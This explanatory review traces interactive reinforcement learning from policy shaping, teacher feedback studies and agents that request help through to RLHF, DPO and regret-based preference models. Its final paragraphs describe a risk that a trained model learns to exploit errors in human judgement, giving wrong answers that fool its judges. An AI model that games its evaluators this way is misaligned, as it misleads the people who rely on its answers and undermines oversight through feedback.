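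Teachers may mean different things by silence. Cederborg and colleagues suggest that one person's silence could mean "acceptable, if not the best", another's "bad, but not a disaster", and a third's nothing at all. They wanted future agents to work out which meaning applied. Robert Loftin and others had already built an algorithm that infers a teacher's habits of silence from their feedback. According to Sahni and colleagues, it outperformed two leading methods in two studies with people, though on a simpler task without sequences of moves. In *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Arzate Cruz and Igarashi still found it unclear how to design methods that adapt to different types of user.

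### Watching the learner and answering its questions

The Pac-Man judges never saw how their labels affected an agent's play. An earlier study from the group suggests that this matters, although its teachers gave demonstrations, not critique. In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration* (2010), Zang, Tian and colleagues asked 20 people to teach a Pac-Man agent by playing the game themselves. Ten played 30 games in a row without any information about the agent's progress. The other ten played 15 games, let the agent practise out of sight for 30 games, and then watched it play. When it went wrong, they could rewind the game and show it what to do, up to 15 times.

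The agents whose teachers could watch finished with higher scores, although those teachers gave only 24 demonstrations on average. These teachers also understood their agents better. All ten could estimate how well the final agent would play, and their general view ("pretty well, though not perfect") matched its win rate of about 88 to 96%. Half of the other group could not give an estimate. Seven of the ten who watched said they changed how they taught, and those whose agents had started badly changed the most.

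The evidence for better learning is modest. Zang and colleagues ran one-sided tests on the difference after each game, and it was significant at game 63 and at the end but not at every game in between. They also turned off the agent's random exploration once people began watching, so that its play would reflect what it had learned, and this could have contributed to the gap. The effect on the teachers is clearer. Everyone who watched felt they had made a difference, compared with half of those who did not watch. When asked how long they would go on teaching, four of the ten said until the agent played satisfactorily, which means they would lose interest before it reached its best.

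Another way to save a teacher's effort is to have the agent decide when to ask for help. In *Exploration from Demonstration for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Subramanian, Isbell and Thomaz based that decision on two statistics. Leverage, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how much a situation differs from the agent's earlier experience. Discrepancy measures the error in the agent's estimate of an action's value, relative to its usual error. If leverage exceeds 0.5 or discrepancy exceeds 2, the screen highlights a familiar situation and the one that triggered the request, and the teacher can either show the agent how to get from the first to the second or decline.

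The agent learns an exploration policy from these short demonstrations and adds a preference for actions it has rarely tried. It then multiplies the result by a policy based on its own Q-values, much as Advise combines two policies. The demonstrations only have to bring the agent to places it knows little about, so they don't have to show good play.

Two people who knew the game tested the method on versions of Frogger with 10, 18 and 34 rows. They gave between 5 and 30 demonstrations, taking no more than 15 minutes in total. This was far less teaching than the tens of thousands of labels in the larger Frogger test of Advise, although the two experiments used different boards and representations of the game. The agent found the best policy sooner than agents that explored by themselves or began with demonstrations of the whole game, and its advantage grew with the size of the board.

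Bad demonstrations did surprisingly little harm. On the largest board, a simulated guide gave at most 23 demonstrations. The agent needed 4,430 episodes when the guide was perfect, 5,218 when 30% of its moves were random, and 7,688 when half were, compared with 10,000 for ordinary random exploration. In *Policy-Based Exploration for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a dissertation that Isbell and Thomaz supervised, Subramanian later used the same kind of statistics to guide exploration with no human help.

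### Critique against spoken advice

None of these studies tested whether people like teaching by critique. Two other Georgia Tech researchers, Krening and Feigh, did so in *Newtonian Action Advice* (2019), which included a direct comparison with policy shaping. They had 24 people each train two agents to find an injured person in a small grid and take them to the exit while avoiding radiation. The participants included a piano teacher, a lawyer and a Marine veteran, and none was a machine-learning expert.

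One agent used policy shaping. People critiqued it aloud in their own words, and software classified each remark as positive or negative. The other agent took advice on its next move: "up", "down", "left" or "right". It followed the advice at once, kept going in that direction for several steps, and did the same whenever it returned to those squares, unless the person gave new advice. Both agents also learned from the task reward by Bayesian Q-learning. Half of the participants began with each agent, and they stopped teaching when they were satisfied or no longer wanted to continue.

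People gave the two agents a statistically similar number of inputs, but the advice agent took less time to train, earned more reward and finished in fewer steps. People also found the advice agent less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond, clearer in how it used their input and better at doing what they intended. All these differences were statistically significant.

The amount of information in each word also affected the comparison between critique and advice. From a single "right", the advice agent learned which of four moves to make on several squares, whereas "bad" ruled out one move on one square. Using a simulated teacher, Krening and Feigh showed that two instructions, "down" and then "right", could be enough for a perfect first attempt. The task also suited advice, because people could see the whole grid and usually knew the best route. In a game they could judge but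 not play well, they might have had little advice to give, and an agent that always obeyed would have repeated their mistakes until they corrected it.

Even so, the participants' complaints point to a problem with policy shaping that tests with oracles could not reveal. Feigh and Krening (2018), in a set of slides titled *The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning*, quote one person who "felt powerless to direct future actions" when giving critique, especially when the agent was about to jump into the radiation. Another did not understand how the agent would use the feedback. In a follow-up study, 24 people trained four versions of an advice agent. They most liked the version that followed each instruction for five steps, and found the one with a two-second delay the most frustrating. A version that followed advice only some of the time, which Feigh and Krening compare to policy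 shaping, also frustrated people more than the one that always obeyed. An Advise agent's caution about feedback protects it from careless teachers, but it can also make teachers who are right feel ignored.

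## How does policy shaping compare with the reward learning behind RLHF?

In policy shaping, the agent learns from the game's own score, and a teacher helps it find good moves sooner. Developers usually start with no such score for how helpful a language model's answers are, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds one from people's judgements. In its usual form, RLHF fits a reward model, a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate a behaviour, and then trains a policy to score well on it.

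Erskine and colleagues, who build on Advise, point out that RLHF methods typically assume there is no task reward, whereas their own method adds feedback to a task reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only methods in which feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective", which excludes policy shaping. By that test, Cobot is closer to RLHF than Advise is, because its users' rewards were its only goal. The survey also lists the Cobot work among the early methods of learning from human rewards.

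### From praise to a reward model

Knox and Stone took an early step towards reward models in 2008 with TAMER, which learns to predict a watching person's praise or criticism for each action in each state. The agent takes the action with the highest prediction and ignores any praise that might follow later, so it has no incentive to repeat a loop of actions to collect more praise.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues fitted a reward model to people's comparisons between short stretches of behaviour. Researchers often cite the paper as the origin of RLHF, although it uses an older name, preference-based reinforcement learning.

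For a language model, the procedure usually starts from a model that has already learned to answer prompts from examples. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model r to these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two responses have equal scores, each has a probability of 0.5 of being the favourite. A lead of 1.39 points raises the probability to 0.8, and a lead of 3 points raises it to 0.95, so people's mistakes are common when two responses are close and rare when one is much better. Advise, by contrast, uses the same consistency C for every action, so a teacher with C = 0.8 is as likely to approve of walking into the ghost as of taking a slightly long route.

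In the last step, the developers train the policy to earn a high score while staying close to where it started. *Meta-Learned Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy in training and π_ref the starting policy. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the size of the penalty for moving. Without that penalty, the policy could drift towards unusual responses that the reward model scores too highly because nobody compared any responses like them.

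### Two formulas side by side

The best possible policy for this objective has a simple form. For one prompt, the objective is the average of r − β ln(π / π_ref) over the policy's responses, which equals −β times the average of ln(π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))). That is largest when π is proportional to the expression under it:

ideal RLHF policy ∝ starting policy × e^(r/β)

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, prove a version of this for responses that unfold in several steps. The comparison with Advise that follows comes from lining up the two formulas, not from a published paper. Advise chooses actions by

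Advise policy ∝ agent's own policy × (C / (1 − C))^D

where D is "rights" minus "wrongs". The two match if D stands in for r and ln(C / (1 − C)) for 1/β. Suppose a language model starts with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for three responses, and the reward model scores them 2, −1 and 0. With β = 0.72, the ideal policy gives them about 0.88, 0.03 and 0.08. Advise gives the same answer for three actions with those starting probabilities and those values of D when C = 0.8. A teacher with C = 0.55 corresponds to a β of about 5, which keeps the policy near its starting point. As C approaches 1, β falls towards zero and the starting policy hardly matters.

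The two methods' numbers measure different things. D helps only in states where someone has given feedback, whereas a reward model can score responses to prompts that no person has seen, which makes RLHF workable for language.

D also keeps growing as labels arrive, while r settles. Advise uses the labels to find out which action is best, whereas a reward model estimates how strongly people prefer one response to another. If people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, the gap between the two responses' scores ends up near 1.39 whether there are a hundred comparisons or a million. In Advise, a hundred labels on one action, 80 of them "right", give D = 60, which makes it practically certain that the action is the best one.

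In Advise, the agent's own policy keeps learning from the task reward and can eventually outweigh misleading labels. In RLHF, the starting policy usually stays fixed during training, and the policy being trained has no second source of information about the goal. β can only limit how far a faulty reward model moves that policy away from the starting one.

### Feedback that depends on the learner

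MacGlashan and colleagues cite policy shaping as one of several methods that treat feedback as a comment on behaviour instead of a reward to maximise. They accept that idea, but their virtual-dog study led them to reject the assumption that the comments do not depend on the learner's current behaviour.

Advise uses a fixed value, C, for the consistency of the teacher's feedback, which is a problem when that feedback changes as the agent learns. Suppose an agent nearly always takes the worst of three actions, and the teacher praises it for trying the middle one. That praise disagrees with the best policy. Once the agent has learned the best action, the teacher criticises the middle one, which agrees with the best policy. Her consistency for that action has gone from near 0 to near 1, so any single value of C would be wrong for part of the training.

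MacGlashan and colleagues' own algorithm, COACH, interprets feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than what the agent would get on average by following its current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the value of the state under that policy. If the agent can currently expect 10 points from a state, an action worth 12 has an advantage of 2. Once the agent always takes that action, V rises to 12 and the advantage falls to zero. A teacher who follows this pattern praises less as the agent improves. COACH raises the probability of an action after praise, lowers it after criticism and changes nothing after silence, so the decline in praise does no harm. The team suggested trying COACH on problems like Cobot's, where users' feedback had dwindled.

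They tested it on a small wheeled robot with a camera. A trainer used a game controller to teach it five behaviours, including following a ball and going back and forth between the ball and a cylinder, and each took less than two minutes. TAMER learned the three simpler ones but tended to forget earlier lessons. In one demonstration, praise caused the forgetting. The trainer had used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large number, to teach the robot to stay still near the ball. Later, a single reward for staying still lowered TAMER's estimate for that action, and the robot drove off. An extra "right" could never have this effect in Advise, because it always raises D.

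The robot study did not include Advise, and its only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who knew how COACH worked. COACH also learns without a task reward, although its authors expected adding one to be straightforward.

### Regret instead of reward

RLHF researchers have since asked a similar question about comparisons. The most common assumption is that people prefer whichever clip of behaviour collects more reward, known as its partial return. Regret is an alternative measure that adds up how far each action falls short of the best one available:

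regret = sum of [ V*(s) − Q*(s, a) ]

The stars mean that the agent acts as well as possible afterwards. In the grid game where the agent loses one point per step, suppose two clips start two squares from the goal. In one the agent takes two steps and reaches the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away from it. Both clips score −2, so under the partial return model people should have no preference. But their regrets are 0 and 4, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a probability of 0.98 that people prefer the first.

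Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work by Knox and others which found that regret fitted a set of human preferences better and led to better reward models. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, they tried to change how people compare clips. People's preferences moved closer to either model when the researchers showed them the relevant numbers or trained them to use that model. The training did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because it was tiring. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some cases. Like the instructions about silence given to the Pac-Man teachers, these results show that feedback depends partly on how someone asks for it.

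The regret model resembles policy shaping, though there is no sign that it was derived from it. Both assume that people judge whether an agent is acting well rather than how much reward it has just collected. Regret also measures the size of a mistake, which a label of "wrong" in policy shaping does not. Unlike COACH, the regret model compares an action with the best policy instead of the current one, so, like policy shaping, it would not fit a teacher whose standards rise as the learner improves.

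### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the ideal RLHF policy in reverse. Taking logarithms gives

r(x, y) = β ln( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant for the prompt

The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one response's score from the other's. This leaves only the policy's own probabilities, which the developers can adjust directly until they fit people's choices. Contrastive preference learning starts from regret and does something similar for longer sequences of actions. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the usual method for language models follows from either partial return or regret, because most training treats a whole response as one action.

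Other methods need only a verdict on each response, which is closer to the "right" and "wrong" that Advise uses. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, start from a target policy that looks much like Advise:

target policy ∝ starting policy × P(success)

They reached it through a line of work that treats RL as probabilistic inference, which makes it another parallel. Their algorithm makes accepted responses more likely and rejected ones less likely, and it can learn from rejections alone if it also stays close to the starting policy. When it learns from people's labels, it assigns accepted responses a success probability of 1 and rejected ones a probability of 0, which in Advise's terms assumes C = 1.

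In 2026, Kim and colleagues compared several direct methods, including KTO, which also learns from separate verdicts, and their own regret-based method, RePO. With a four-billion-parameter model, the length-corrected win rates on one test of response quality were 33% for DPO, 52% for KTO and 55% for RePO. On a second test, KTO had 64% and RePO 60%. The training preferences were synthetic and other language models judged the responses, so these results do not show which method describes people best.

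Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) combine the two kinds of feedback in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*. They train simulated robots on people's preferences between behaviours and on separate "safe" or "unsafe" labels, without fitting a reward model to either. These labels limit what the policy may do, whereas labels in Advise only change how likely the agent is to choose an action.

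### Extending Advise

Three projects that cite the 2013 paper by Griffith and colleagues develop policy shaping further. In *Extending Policy Shaping to Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz (2021) replaced Advise's counts with a neural network, so that a label given in one state could also affect similar states. The network predicts the probability that an action is best, and its training allows for a fraction 1 − C of the labels being wrong. As in Advise, the agent multiplies this prediction by its own policy.

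They tested Deep Policy Shaping on a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target, with a trained program as the teacher. They averaged the results over 100 random choices of settings, because tuning the settings with a real person would be impractical. With perfect feedback, the agent earned 16% more reward over training than one without a teacher, and 11% more than an agent using a form of TAMER. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, its advantage over the untaught agent shrank to about 4%, which could have been chance. With 40% wrong, it did no better than the untaught agent, while the TAMER agent did 6% worse.

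A longer version, *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, also tuned the settings. Deep Policy Shaping then beat the TAMER agent by 14% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. However, the method always received the true value of C, and it brought back the rate at which the influence of feedback fades, a setting that Advise had done without.

Erskine and colleagues tried to make each label more useful. After each game, their agent asks about the actions it is least sure of and combines the answers of several teachers according to how reliable each appears. They tested it with four simulated teachers whose C ranged from 0.9 down to 0.3. On Pac-Man, asking about random moves raised the score over training from 547 to 632, and asking about uncertain moves raised it to 661. In a taxi game with many good routes, the choice of questions made almost no difference.

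Their most practical test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes, in which the agent chose insulin doses. The table shows the share of time during training that blood glucose stayed in the healthy range.

| Simulated patient | No feedback | Feedback on random actions | Feedback on uncertain actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 36.7% | 49.5% | 54.4% |
| Adolescent | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 60.6% | 80.4% | 88.6% |

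These are large gains, but they come from three virtual patients and from teachers who had been trained on the task as programs.

In *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, Dagenais and David (2025) have advisers rate squares on a grid from −2 to +2 before the agent starts and attach an uncertainty u between 0 and 1 to their advice. For the most favourable rating, the rule amounts to multiplying the odds on a move to that square by 1/u, before rescaling. An uncertainty of 0.2 multiplies the odds by 5 and one of 0.8 by 1.25, close to the effect of a single "right" in Advise at C = 0.8 and C = 0.55 respectively.

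On a 12-by-12 frozen lake full of holes, an agent without advice reached the goal about 700 times in 10,000 attempts. When one of the researchers rated a tenth of the squares with the uncertainty, u, set to 0, the agent succeeded 9,768 times. At u = 0.4 it succeeded 6,121 times, and from u = 0.6 upwards the benefit was no longer statistically significant. But the adviser could see the whole map, and the researchers set u artificially. The experiment therefore measured how much performance suffers when good advice gets too little weight, not the harm from trusting bad advice.

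### Teachers who are wrong more often than right

Advise depends on a teacher who can recognise the best action more often than not. If she cannot, but the agent assumes she can, more feedback makes the agent more confident in the wrong answer. For example, if her true C is 0.4, the agent assumes 0.8, and she labels the best action 20 times, the expected result is 8 "rights" and 12 "wrongs", so D = −4. The best action's weight is then 4⁻⁴, which gives it odds of 1 to 256 against an unlabelled action. After 40 labels, the odds are 1 to 65,536.

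An agent can recover if it learns that C is below one half. At C = 0.3, the teacher is usually mistaken, so each "wrong" more than doubles an action's weight. Erskine and colleagues' agent can discover that C is this low by checking the labels against the task reward it receives. With two possible actions and no other evidence, labels from someone who is right 30% of the time look exactly like labels from someone who is right 70% of the time and holds the opposite view. RLHF usually has no task reward to tell them apart.

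Adding teachers helps only if they make different mistakes. If five people share a misconception and each labels the best action 20 times with C = 0.4, D falls to −20 and the odds against that action rise to about a trillion to one. A method that estimates teachers' reliability partly from their agreement may also rate the one person who sees the error as unreliable.

Such errors are most likely where people cannot easily check the work. Kim and colleagues note that developers can use programs to check a model's answers when training it on mathematics and code, but need human feedback for tasks such as safety-critical decisions and teaching, where reliable tests are hard to write. Kaufmann and colleagues report a concern that agents will learn to exploit errors in human judgement. If a wrong answer fools most of the people who judge it, their C for that answer is below one half, and training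 on their approval makes the model more likely to give it.
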